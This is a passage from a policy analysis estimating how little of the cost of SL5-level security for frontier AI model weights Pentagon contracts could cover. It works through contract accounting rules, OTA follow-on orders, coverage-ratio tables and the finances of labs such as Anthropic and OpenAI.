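A lab that received its whole $200 million ceiling over two years would get $100 million a year. It might spend $30 million a year on 60 engineers, $30 million on computing, $5 million on administration and $15 million on security for the contract itself, such as cleared staff and equipment for classified networks. That would leave a profit of $20 million. These figures are assumptions, and the profit would disappear if the job took 100 engineers instead of 60.

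The payment first covers the security that the contract requires, which is meant to protect the Pentagon's information. A lab could spend the full $15 million without making its research network any harder to steal from.

Profit also depends on what the lab sells. Engineers' time is expensive, and the 2025 agreements call for a lot of it. Access to a finished model costs the lab little beyond computing, so a portal like GenAI.mil could be more profitable than a prototype. But discounts reduce that advantage. If computing costs half the list price, the lab earns $50 on usage listed at $100, but only $10 after a 40 percent discount like the one Anthropic offered federal agencies.

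### Charging security as overhead

Under a cost-based contract, the government reimburses a company's acceptable costs and adds a fee. Federal law caps a fixed fee for research work at 15 percent of the estimated cost, so a company with such contracts pays for its security mainly through reimbursement.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the rules for ordinary federal purchases. Site security is usually an indirect cost because it serves all of a company's work. SamSearch's *FAR 31.203—Indirect costs* explains that a company collects such costs in pools and spreads each pool over its contracts using a common base, such as labor costs. The government rewrote the FAR in 2025, but the new text in the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 31 Model Text* (2025) keeps a section on indirect costs.

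Some SL5 requirements fit the rules well. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-29 Plant protection costs*, a company may charge for guards' wages and equipment, depreciation on protective structures, and the expense of meeting military requirements. A shielded building would probably qualify. But because the rule allows depreciation rather than the purchase price, a lab would have to pay for the building upfront and recover the government's share over many years.

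Contract money is poorly suited to covering delay and slower research, because a lab cannot bill the Pentagon for finishing a model late. These two costs account for about $1.4 billion of the $2.4 billion central estimate.

#### The government's share

The larger obstacle is that the government pays only its share of a company's pooled costs. If a company spends *S* on security and the Pentagon accounts for a fraction *p* of its business, the company can charge the Pentagon about *S* × *p*. The table compares a lab with Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense manufacturer. Lockheed reported that the Pentagon supplied about 65 percent of its $71 billion in sales in 2024. The $1 billion security bill is an assumption for both companies.

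| Company | Pentagon's share of sales | Security bill | Charged to the Pentagon | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 0.2% | $1 billion | $2 million | $998 million |
| Lockheed Martin | 65% | $1 billion | $650 million | $350 million |

The lab's 0.2 percent is generous because it assumes the Pentagon pays the full $100 million a year to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Sales are only a stand-in for the base a company's accountants would use, and a company can charge less if some of its Pentagon work is at fixed commercial prices. Neither adjustment would close a gap of more than 300 to one.

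Each extra $1 billion of defense work would raise the Pentagon's share of the lab's revenue by about two percentage points and recover only about $20 million of the security bill. To cover half the bill, the Pentagon would have to supply half the lab's revenue, or $25 billion a year.

A lab might try to escape this arithmetic by building a secure site that serves only the Pentagon and charging the Pentagon for the whole site as a direct cost, meaning one that belongs to a particular contract. But the lab would still have a copy of the same weights on its own network. A thief would take that less protected copy, so the Pentagon would have paid to secure only one of the two copies. The lab also couldn't simply redraw its accounts to shift the shared costs onto the Pentagon, because the FAR restricts how companies may break up the base.

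None of these rules applies automatically to the 2025 agreements, which are OTAs and fall outside the FAR. The two sides could write a similar arrangement into an OTA, but recent law points toward simpler purchases. According to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*, the defense act for fiscal 2026 raised the threshold for the government's cost accounting standards to $35 million to reduce paperwork for technology firms. Those standards govern how contractors measure and divide their costs. A lab that sells at a commercial price avoids these standards but has to recover its security spending through the price it charges every customer.

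#### What contractors spend on protecting secrets

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors how the government handles classified information, used to publish estimates of what agencies and contractors spent on protecting it. These estimates give a sense of how much security money passes through the defense industry. The table uses ISOO's *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities*, *2007 Report to the President* and *2017 Report to the President*.

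| Year | Government agencies | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2007 | $8.65 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 2017 | $18.39 billion | $1.49 billion |

The government's own spending more than doubled over these 12 years, while the contractors' total was the same at the end as at the start, even before adjusting for inflation. By 2017 the government was spending 12 times as much as all its contractors combined.

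The contractors' $1.49 billion was also spread across many sites. The Department of Defense's 2017 *Supporting Statement B* puts the number of contractor facilities approved to store classified material at 3,888, which works out to about $383,000 each. Large sites must spend far more and small ones less, but the central estimate of $0.96 billion for one lab's direct SL5 costs is about 2,500 times that average and nearly two-thirds of what the entire industry spent in 2017. Contractors may well recover most of their classified-security spending from the government, but the system has not had to cover costs this large for a single company.

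These numbers are rough. ISOO based its 2007 estimate on a sample of 593 volunteer companies. By 2020 the Pentagon was choosing facilities at random, but the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement* from that year allowed about 1,150 security officers half an hour each to fill in an online questionnaire. The survey covered only classified information, so it left out what companies spent guarding their own trade secrets, which are more like model weights.

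The 2017 total seems to be the latest one published. In a September 2018 memo, included in the Federation of American Scientists' list *Information Security Oversight Office*, ISOO suspended its collection of classification statistics for that year. The spending section of ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has no figure for contractors and warns that agencies' own cost data fluctuate too much to support firm conclusions. Agencies reported $1.5 billion for security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether spending or bookkeeping had changed.

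### A larger order after a successful prototype

The 2025 agreements may matter most for the production contracts that can follow them. The law on prototype OTAs, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, lets the Pentagon give a company a production contract without a new competition if officials chose the company for the prototype through competitive procedures and the company completed the prototype successfully. A production contract can pay for making the product, sustaining it, or putting it into wider use.

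A production agreement can be much larger than the prototype agreement it follows. Microsoft's 2018 prototype agreement for a soldier's headset was worth up to about $480 million. The 2021 production agreement had a ceiling of $22 billion, about 46 times as much. At the same multiple, a $200 million AI prototype would lead to a ceiling of about $9 billion.

A large production order needs more approval than a prototype. Above $100 million, a senior official must declare in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives and must notify the defense committees in Congress. For a prototype, the duty to notify Congress starts only above $500 million. Officials who can approve a production order above $100 million include the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The chief of CDAO, which made the 2025 awards, is not among them, so that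 office could not approve a large follow-on alone.

The defense act for fiscal 2026 opened another path to a large order. In a commercial solutions opening, the Pentagon publishes a general call and reviewers choose among the products companies offer. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that officials can now follow such a competition with a sole-source production contract for any commercial product or service, where the law previously required an innovative one. They still have to justify the choice. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) adds that these awards can themselves be OTAs, so the company can negotiate terms such as who owns the data. A lab could therefore get a large order even if nothing came of its 2025 prototype.

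The OTA statute can also require a company to share a prototype's cost. Sources outside the federal government must cover at least a third of it unless a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution participates significantly, or a senior official finds exceptional circumstances. Under that rule, a company receiving $200 million from the Pentagon would have to find at least $100 million more. It generally could not count money spent before the agreement took effect, such as the cost of a secure site it had already built.

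The frontier labs probably avoid this rule, because a company counts as nontraditional if it has not recently held a contract under the full cost accounting standards. The rule does not apply to follow-on production.

A larger order would still fund security only through profit or overhead. If the lab in the earlier example won $1 billion a year in production work and kept the same 20 percent, it would have $200 million to spend as it liked. That could cover a fifth of a $1 billion security bill, but the lab could win the order without making its weights any safer.

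### Paying for the security itself

The Pentagon could instead specify the protection it wants and pay for it. The OTA statute is broad enough to allow at least a trial, since it defines a prototype project to include a proof of concept or a process. But the project must be directly relevant to the work of Pentagon personnel or to improving systems the Pentagon uses or plans to acquire. A weight enclave for a model the military intends to buy would have a good case for meeting that test, while one for a lab's unreleased research models would have a weaker case.

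The 100 shielded racks for such a trial would cost $10 million at the $100,000 per rack assumed earlier. Officials could add a milestone to an existing agreement and pay once outside testers had tried and failed to get data out of the enclave faster than its hardware limit allowed. A working enclave would have other costs, such as its shielded room and the staff to run it, but the total would probably still fit under a 2025 ceiling.

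The statute would also let the Pentagon help a lab without paying it, because an agreement may provide for finished prototypes to go to a different contractor as government-furnished equipment. The Pentagon could pay a chip maker to build accelerators with the protections SL5 needs, then supply them to a lab for defense work. The equipment would normally remain government property and be used for the government's contract, so the lab could not freely install it across its own data centers.

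#### Chips, clouds and leases

The closest precedent for buying security on a large scale is Secure Enclave, a program to expand the trusted manufacture of advanced chips for the US government. Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion for it in September 2024. The program is unrelated to enclaves for model weights. The maximum award is about 70 percent of the central estimate of $4.2 billion for SL5's extra construction and development. The US government has therefore shown that it will spend this kind of money to protect a technology it depends on.

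However, the money was an industrial subsidy from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that supports American chip factories. Bloomberg had reported earlier in 2024 that the Pentagon dropped a plan to contribute up to $2.5 billion itself. In August 2025, the government used the Secure Enclave award, by then put at $3.2 billion, and $5.7 billion in grants it had not yet paid to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. A lab that accepted public money on this scale might also end up with the government as a shareholder.

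Contract money has paid for secure chip production too. In September 2023, GlobalFoundries, another chip maker, announced a ten-year Pentagon contract, worth up to $3.1 billion, for securely made chips. The Pentagon initially committed $17.3 million, about half a percent of the maximum and an even smaller opening share than the AI labs received.

The best-known example for a secured data center is the private cloud that Amazon built for the CIA under a 2013 contract, which press reports valued at up to $600 million over ten years. The contract gave Amazon a dependable customer for a facility that few others would have needed. Amazon did not have to bring its commercial data centers up to the CIA's standard, and a lab that built a site for the Pentagon could likewise limit the stricter security to that site.

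A long lease on a secured site would cost much more today. By the earlier estimates, a 100-megawatt site costs about $850 million a year to own and run, and SL5 would add about $450 million, so a tenant would have to pay roughly $1.3 billion a year just to cover the owner's costs. Congress also provides most operating money one year at a time, so agencies commonly commit to one year with options to extend. An owner who needs a decade of rent to pay for the building would risk the agency not extending the lease.

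The government can also lease land to companies. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose AI data centers on unused land at five of its bases. A company would pay rent, but its site would be inside a guarded military perimeter, which might save it some of the cost of fences and patrols.

The OTA statute has a separate pilot program for new construction techniques that improve military installations. Officials may start two projects a year until September 2030, and all the projects together may not exceed $300 million. At the central estimate of $12 million per megawatt plus 20 percent for shielding, $300 million would build about 21 megawatts of capacity, not including computers. The program could test whether shielding works at the scale of a data hall and what it costs. Nevo's government-owned sites would need a far larger program.

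### Security as a condition of sale

The last route resembles one that Mitch and colleagues sketched. The Pentagon would buy only from labs that reach a certain level of security, and the labs would pay for it themselves.

There is a strong case that a Pentagon security requirement could help pay for security by bringing in other customers, even if the contract itself is smaller than the security bill. A lab weighs that bill against everything it stands to gain or lose, and defense revenue is a small part of that. Banks, hospitals and allied governments also want to know whose models are safe to rely on, and most of them cannot test a lab's defenses themselves. A Pentagon requirement would give them a way to judge. If a lab with $50 billion in revenue keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $1.9 billion in new sales, an increase of less than 4 percent, to cover $0.96 billion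 a year in security.

A requirement would also ease the problem Brundage describes, in which the first company to adopt strict security falls behind its rivals. If every lab had to meet the same rule to sell to the Pentagon, none could gain an advantage by skipping it, at least in that market.

Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars, which is some evidence that the Pentagon's judgment can affect a company's other business. If the claim is even partly true, avoiding a security-based exclusion could be worth more to a lab than the $1 billion it would have to spend to do so. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was publicly labeled a supply-chain risk, and a lab that merely failed to qualify for a contract would attract much less attention.

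#### Would the rule reach the weights?

A buyer's security requirements usually cover the systems that the buyer uses, and a lab's most valuable weights may be on other systems. The main American program for contractor security has this limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, says the program exists to protect classified information that the government releases to contractors. By GAO's count, the Pentagon is in charge of the program for 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts. Weights that a lab trained with its own money on its own data are not information that the government released.

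A contractor may not need secure premises of its own. In March 2026, members of the program's advisory committee heard about an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems (NISPPAC, 2026). A frontier lab could do something similar by selling through a cloud company that already has classified facilities. This would leave the lab's own network outside the rules, as in the loophole Mitch and colleagues describe.

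Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it acquires, and these must address the risk of theft. This comes much closer to protecting weights than the classified-information program does. But the requirements cover only systems the Pentagon acquires, and nobody outside a lab has yet bought that lab's unreleased models.

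Congress can go further by law. Section 889 of the defense act for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers as a substantial part of its systems, even if the company doesn't use that equipment on federal work. A similar rule for AI could cover every copy of a lab's weights, including those of unreleased models. Complying would require far more of a company than replacing cameras and routers did, and Congress may be growing less willing to add conditions to contracts. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the next defense act, lists a section to limit certain contract clauses in purchases of commercial products and services.

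Existing security conditions also cost contractors far less than SL5 would. By the Small Business Administration's estimates, certification costs about $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, contractors spent an average of $155,204 a year on cybersecurity, and 68 percent expected their cybersecurity budgets to grow over the next year, which fits the idea that requirements raise spending. But the direct cost of SL5 is about 6,000 times the average budget in the survey, and companies that will pay the smaller sum to keep their customers might refuse to pay the larger one.

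The Pentagon would have trouble enforcing an SL5 rule now because no lab meets that level. The rule would leave the military with no frontier models, and Michael wants several suppliers. Officials could require SL3 first, which takes six to 12 months to implement, and set later deadlines for SL4 and SL5. The labs would then have a reason to order buildings and chips early, if they believed the Pentagon would drop a supplier it depended on for missing a deadline.

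## How much of the cost could defense contracts cover?

If the Pentagon paid a lab the full $200 million of a 2025 agreement over two years, the profit would cover about 2 percent of the direct cost of SL5 protection each year. Profit on the $2 million actually committed to each lab would cover about 0.02 percent. To cover the full direct cost from profit, a lab would need roughly $4.8 billion of defense work a year. Anthropic could already pay that cost from the cash it holds, so a lack of money is probably not keeping it from SL5.

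### The coverage ratio

This formula gives the coverage ratio:

*coverage ratio = (margin × yearly contract revenue) ÷ (yearly running cost + one-off cost ÷ years of use)*

The results below use the earlier estimate's yearly costs of $0.24 billion in the low case, $0.96 billion in the central case and $3.9 billion in the high case. These include a charge for capital, which dividing the one-off cost by the years of use would leave out. That simpler method would lower the central cost to about $0.75 billion and raise its coverage ratios by a little more than a quarter. All three cases count only direct costs, not those of delay or slower research.

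For a full ceiling at a 20 percent margin, set against the central cost, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The Pentagon pays $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year.
2. After paying for the work, the lab keeps 20 percent, or $20 million a year.
3. Guards, engineers, vetting and upkeep cost $250 million a year.
4. Shielding the building and offices costs $2.6 billion. At Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 for buildings, that is about $340 million a year.
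5. Shielded racks and technology development cost $1.55 billion. At the factor of 0.24 for equipment, that is about $370 million a year.
6. The costs add up to $960 million a year, and $20 million is 2.1 percent of that.

The table repeats this for every combination of revenue, margin and cost.

| Contract revenue for one lab | Margin | Profit per year | Low cost | Central cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
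| $2 million over two years | 20% | $0.2 million | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| | 50% | $0.5 million | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| | 100% | $1 million | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| $200 million over two years | 20% | $20 million | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |
| | 50% | $50 million | 21% | 5% | 1.3% |
| | 100% | $100 million | 42% | 10% | 2.6% |
| $800 million over two years | 20% | $80 million | 33% | 8% | 2% |
| | 50% | $200 million | 83% | 21% | 5% |
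| | 100% | $400 million | 167% | 42% | 10% |
| $1 billion every year | 20% | $200 million | 83% | 21% | 5% |
| | 50% | $500 million | 208% | 52% | 13% |
| | 100% | $1 billion | 417% | 104% | 26% |

The 20 percent margin comes from the earlier staffing example. A lab might reach 50 percent by selling access to a finished model near its list price. No ordinary sale has a 100 percent margin, because the work always costs something. The 100 percent rows represent a Pentagon payment for security alone, on top of the price of the work.

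The $800 million case assumes that one lab collects all four ceilings, which the agreements as signed don't allow. It tests whether the Pentagon spreads its money too thinly by using four suppliers. Giving it all to one lab would raise the central ratio only from 2 to 8 percent. The $1 billion case is also hypothetical for a lab, though the Army's agreement with Palantir would average $1 billion a year if the Army bought the full $10 billion over ten years.

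Defense work covers the full cost in only four of the 36 combinations, and three of those rely on the low cost estimate, which uses a favorable value for every guess. If the cost includes delay and slower research, the central estimate rises to $2.4 billion a year. At a 20 percent margin, defense contracts then cover 0.8 percent of the cost if they pay out their full ceiling, and 8 percent if they bring in $1 billion a year.

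The ratio also makes a short contract look better than it is, because it covers only the years when the Pentagon pays. A lab would have to spend about $4.2 billion on construction, racks and development before the protection worked. A two-year agreement paid in full would produce $40 million in profit, about 1 percent of the upfront cost, and the building would still need guards and upkeep long after the agreement ended.

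Charging security to the Pentagon as overhead would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the ratio for a lab with $50 billion in revenue.

### How large would the contract have to be?

At a ratio of 100 percent, profit from the contract would cover the full yearly security cost. This break-even contract has yearly revenue equal to that cost divided by the profit margin.

| Margin | Low cost | Central cost | High cost | Central cost with delay and slower research |
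|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $19.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $7.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 100% | $0.24 billion | $0.96 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.4 billion |

To cover the central cost estimate at a 20 percent margin, one lab would need the equivalent of 48 agreements like those of 2025, all paid in full at the same time. Federal AI contract obligations to all vendors average about $2.9 billion a year, by Brookings' count. Palantir, one of the government's most successful software suppliers, currently earns revenue from the whole US government at a rate of about $3.2 billion a year, and a lab would need one and a half times that.

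The Pentagon could afford $4.8 billion, about half a percent of its budget of nearly a trillion dollars. But even if the lab spent all its profit on security, the Pentagon would be paying $5 for every dollar of protection. This makes sense only if the Pentagon wants $4.8 billion of AI work for its own sake. If its main aim were to protect the weights, it would do better to pay for the protection directly, at about a fifth of the price.

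### What the labs can pay themselves

Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected earlier reports that had put OpenAI's figure about $20 billion higher.

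Third-quarter results are a useful check on run rates, which nobody audits. Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). OpenAI had $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that both were still losing money on operations.

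| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| One year of a full Pentagon ceiling ($100 million), as a share of run rate | 0.12% | 0.2% |
| Central direct cost of SL5 ($0.96 billion a year) | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Central cost with delay and slower research ($2.4 billion a year) | 3% | 4.8% |

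Even if both run rates were double the true figures, a contract paid up to its full ceiling would be less than half a percent of either company's revenue. The awards were a larger share of revenue when the Pentagon made them. At $100 million a year, an award would have been about 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

#### Computing and cash

Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, or $107 million a day, based on its earning $1.70 for every dollar of that spending. The full $200 million contract ceiling would pay for less than two days of this spending, while a year of SL5's direct costs would equal nine days of it.

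Anthropic's future commitments are larger still. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the share prospectus as saying that one set of deals, with SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. That is $37 billion a year, enough to run about four one-gigawatt sites at Epoch AI's estimated cost. The central estimate for the direct cost of SL5 at four sites would be about $2.7 billion a year, because each site would need its own shielding and guards but the sites could share engineers and new technology. If a defense contract paid its full ceiling at a 20 percent margin, the profit would cover 0.7 percent of that cost.

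Anthropic can pay sums like these because it has kept most of the money it has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the prospectus as listing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. The share sale in November raised another $81 billion. At an assumed interest rate of 3 percent, the June holdings alone would earn about $4 billion a year, four times the central estimate of the direct cost of SL5.

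Much of that cash is already committed. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $108 billion a year, more than the company's current run rate. According to press coverage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay most of its cloud contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. The company is counting on fast growth, and if growth stalled, its managers would look for spending to cut, and security spending that customers never see would be an easy target.

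OpenAI has less room. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Because OpenAI spends more than it takes in, it would have to raise any security money from investors. The direct cost of SL5 would add about 2 percent to the 2026 burn. OpenAI had just raised an initial $11 billion in a new funding round, enough to cover that cost for more than 11 years. Cash could still constrain OpenAI, but Pentagon money on the present scale would not relieve that constraint, because a contract paid up to its full ceiling would cover less than two days of cash burn.

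The other two holders of 2025 agreements, xAI and Google, belong to larger companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public. Anthropic alone will pay SpaceX about 370 times as much each year as the Pentagon would if it spent the agreement's full ceiling. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud over multiple years.

#### What they spend on security now

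Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a security budget, so the best available evidence is about staff. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Anthropic has moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (getting a model to behave in line with human values and intentions) and is moving more than 100 others. If the total is 150 people at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, they cost $75 million a year. Only part of that goes to protecting weights, whereas the central estimate of SL5's cost includes 300 extra security engineers.

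But such a move costs more than the engineer's salary. Anthropic's revenue per employee was about $6.6 million over the year to September, so its managers may well value a good engineer's product work at far more than the salary. A contract that covered only the salary would not make up the difference.

### Is cash the constraint?

The best evidence about what holds a rich lab back comes from a delay at Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and he denied that any incident had prompted the decision. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead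 Of IPO* reports that the prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft.

Anthropic had well over $100 billion when it made this decision, and it still needed those weeks. Presumably the engineers who understood its systems could not work any faster, or the work had to happen before training began. In either case, more money would not have helped much, and $20 million a year from the Pentagon would have made no difference.

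The delay was probably expensive. If the next model raises Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent when it comes out, six weeks without it would cost about $0.9 billion in sales at a run rate of $81 billion, nearly as much as a year of SL5's direct costs. The 10 percent is an assumption, and some customers would buy later, but the company evidently accepted a cost much larger than anything the Pentagon has offered.

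Six weeks is too short to construct a shielded building or design a new chip, and Amodei doesn't claim the work will bring Anthropic to SL5. But he describes highly restricted computing clusters meant to make the company's model designs harder to steal, which sound like a step toward the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard. No outside assessor has publicly assessed how much the delay improved security, and some of the time went to alignment.

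Anthropic also can't get a shielded data center just by spending more, because it rents much of its computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. It would have to persuade an owner to rebuild a site, or commission a new one and wait for it to be built. The owner would pass the cost on in the rent, and might charge extra for space that few other tenants would want. A Pentagon contract with Anthropic would give the owner no direct reason to agree.

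#### Would a rich lab choose to pay?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. thezvi is more skeptical. He thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The six-week delay is evidence against that reading, though it is a mild test compared with years of work under SL5 rules.

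Anthropic's founders could probably commit 1 or 2 percent of revenue to SL5 even if other shareholders objected. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the law requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. If the founders don't commit the money, the likely reasons are those Brundage describes, slower research and fear of losing ground to rivals.

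Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for delaying training by six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A one-day price change can have many causes, and Amodei published a long essay on AI policy at the same time. Still, the rise weakens the case that a company can't afford to take security seriously alone.

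OpenAI is in a harder position because it needs investors to cover its losses every year, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Its managers would have to explain to those investors why they were spending a billion dollars on security that slows research and brings in no customers. A Pentagon security requirement might help them justify the spending even if the contract paid almost nothing.

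### Could contract money pay for one part?

A small sum might still pay for a useful part of SL5. The table splits the central direct cost into parts, each including its share of construction and upkeep, and gives the yearly defense revenue needed to cover each part at a 20 percent margin.

| Part | Yearly cost | Defense revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra guards | $15 million | $75 million |
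| Vetting and monitoring of 1,000 people | $20 million | $100 million |
| Shielded offices | $30 million | $150 million |
| Extra security engineers | $150 million | $750 million |
| Chip and software development | $180 million | $900 million |
| Shielded racks | $208 million | $1.04 billion |
| Shielded building | $360 million | $1.8 billion |

Profit on the full contract ceiling would cover either the vetting or the extra guards, with a little left over after the guards. The money committed so far, at $200,000 of profit a year, would pay to vet and monitor ten people.

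Funding one part of the security does not provide a proportional share of the protection, because a thief needs only one open route. Vetting has some value by itself because it also protects research know-how, but a lab that vetted everyone and kept its weights on an ordinary network would still be far from SL5.

A pilot enclave would be a better use of a small sum. The 100 shielded racks described earlier would cost $10 million, or half a year's profit if the contract ceiling were fully spent. The pilot would be worth funding whoever pays, because the results would be useful beyond the lab that built the enclave. Nobody yet knows what SCIF-grade shielding costs at scale or how much a strict limit on outgoing data would disrupt research. If the pilot showed that shielding adds 5 percent to the cost of a building rather than 20 percent, the central estimate for a gigawatt site would fall by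 about $270 million a year.

#### Money is interchangeable

If a lab already plans to spend $20 million on vetting and then earns $20 million on a Pentagon contract, its accountants can record the contract as having paid for the vetting. But the lab is no safer than it would have been without the contract, and it has $20 million more to spend on something else.

Most of the contract revenue would go to computing. Anthropic spent about 59 percent of its third-quarter revenue on computing. If it spent an extra $20 million the same way, about $12 million would go to computing. If security receives 1 percent of revenue (an assumption, since the real figure is private), it would get $200,000.

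The Pentagon can partly avoid this by paying only for things a lab would not otherwise do, and only after an outside tester has confirmed that they work. The pilot enclave suits this approach because no lab seems to have built one to the SL5 draft. Vetting is harder to pay for this way, because labs already screen staff and it would be difficult to prove which checks the contract had added. Even with the enclave, officials would have to guess whether the lab had planned to build one anyway.

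### Smaller developers

The argument that cash is not the constraint applies to companies with tens of billions of dollars, but it may not apply to a startup like Reflection AI, one of the eight companies the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May. Reflection has said it intends to release its models' weights for anyone to download, so SL5 protection would matter only for weights it has not yet released and for the know-how behind the models.

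A small developer that kept its weights secret could also cover only a small part of the cost with defense contracts. For a company with $200 million in yearly revenue, SL5 protection for a single 100-megawatt site would directly cost about $450 million a year by the earlier estimate, more than twice its revenue. A Pentagon contract paid up to its full ceiling would increase that revenue by half, but at a 20 percent margin the profit would cover only 4.4 percent of the security cost. That is double the share for a large lab with a gigawatt site. The company would need about $2.25 billion of defense work a year to cover the full security cost from profit.

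Such a company would do better to rent space in someone else's secure site, and its contract might reasonably cover the rent for the part used for Pentagon work. The company may not need SL5 anyway, since a state has little reason to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model that trails the leading ones.

Contract money could help a small developer reach the lower security levels, though. The $20 million from a contract paid up to its ceiling would cover 40 security engineers at $500,000 each, which might take a small company much of the way to SL3. If the company would otherwise have to choose between those engineers and its next training run, a Pentagon contract could determine whether it hires them.
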